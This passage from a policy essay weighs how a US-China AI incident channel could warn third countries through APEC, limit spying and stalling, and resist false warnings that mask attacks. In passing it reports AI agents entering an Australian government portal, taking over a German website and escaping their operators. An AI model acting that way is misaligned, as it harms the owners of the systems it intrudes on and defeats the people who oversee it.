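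Countries such as Australia have a direct interest in the incident channel. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal and took over a German website, but a channel between only the US and China would not have warned Australia or Germany. A wider forum could alert every affected country and would be harder for one new president to abandon. It would also be slower, and governments would share less with dozens of others present. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) includes both rivals, and the Chinese chair of its senior officials' meeting said in November that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Such a consensus is easier to reach than a rule about who must call whom. It would be sensible to test the procedure between two governments before opening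 it to others, but to include a way to warn third countries from the start.

### The case against talking

Sceptics worry that the other side will use the talks to collect intelligence. An American engineer who explains why an agent escaped may reveal how the model works, and Chinese officials' questions may reveal what China does not yet understand. The risk is real, and former US officials have recommended safety talks as a way to learn about China's progress. Delegations can reduce it by agreeing what each will disclose and by starting with incidents that companies have already made public. Some of what they learn would also be reassuring. If Chinese officials learned that an American company could reliably shut down its agents, they would have less reason to treat the next accident as an attack.

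Another worry is that either government could use talks to stall the other. Beijing has an interest in slowing new American export controls, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Chinese officials should "negotiate night and day" with friendly parts of Trump's team before the December G20 summit. A Chinese sceptic could suspect Washington of talking about safety while American companies extend their lead. So far the talks have not delayed much. The United States issued its chip rule between two rounds, and neither country is known to have slowed its AI development because of the talks. But Xiao's request for a quiet period before each dialogue would strengthen the sceptics' case, since a government could keep asking for one more meeting. A fixed calendar and a short quiet period, perhaps two weeks, would limit this risk.

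An attacker could also exploit the incident channel. If officials learn to believe early warnings, a government could send one to make a deliberate attack look like an accident, then continue the attack while the other side investigates. No procedure can rule this out, so the hospital's technicians should remove the agent at once, whatever the caller tells them, and Chinese officials should use the call to decide whether to retaliate, not whether to defend the network. A false warning would then gain the attacker little time inside the hospital's network, and if the records the attacker sent did not match the hospital's own, Beijing would have evidence of the deception.
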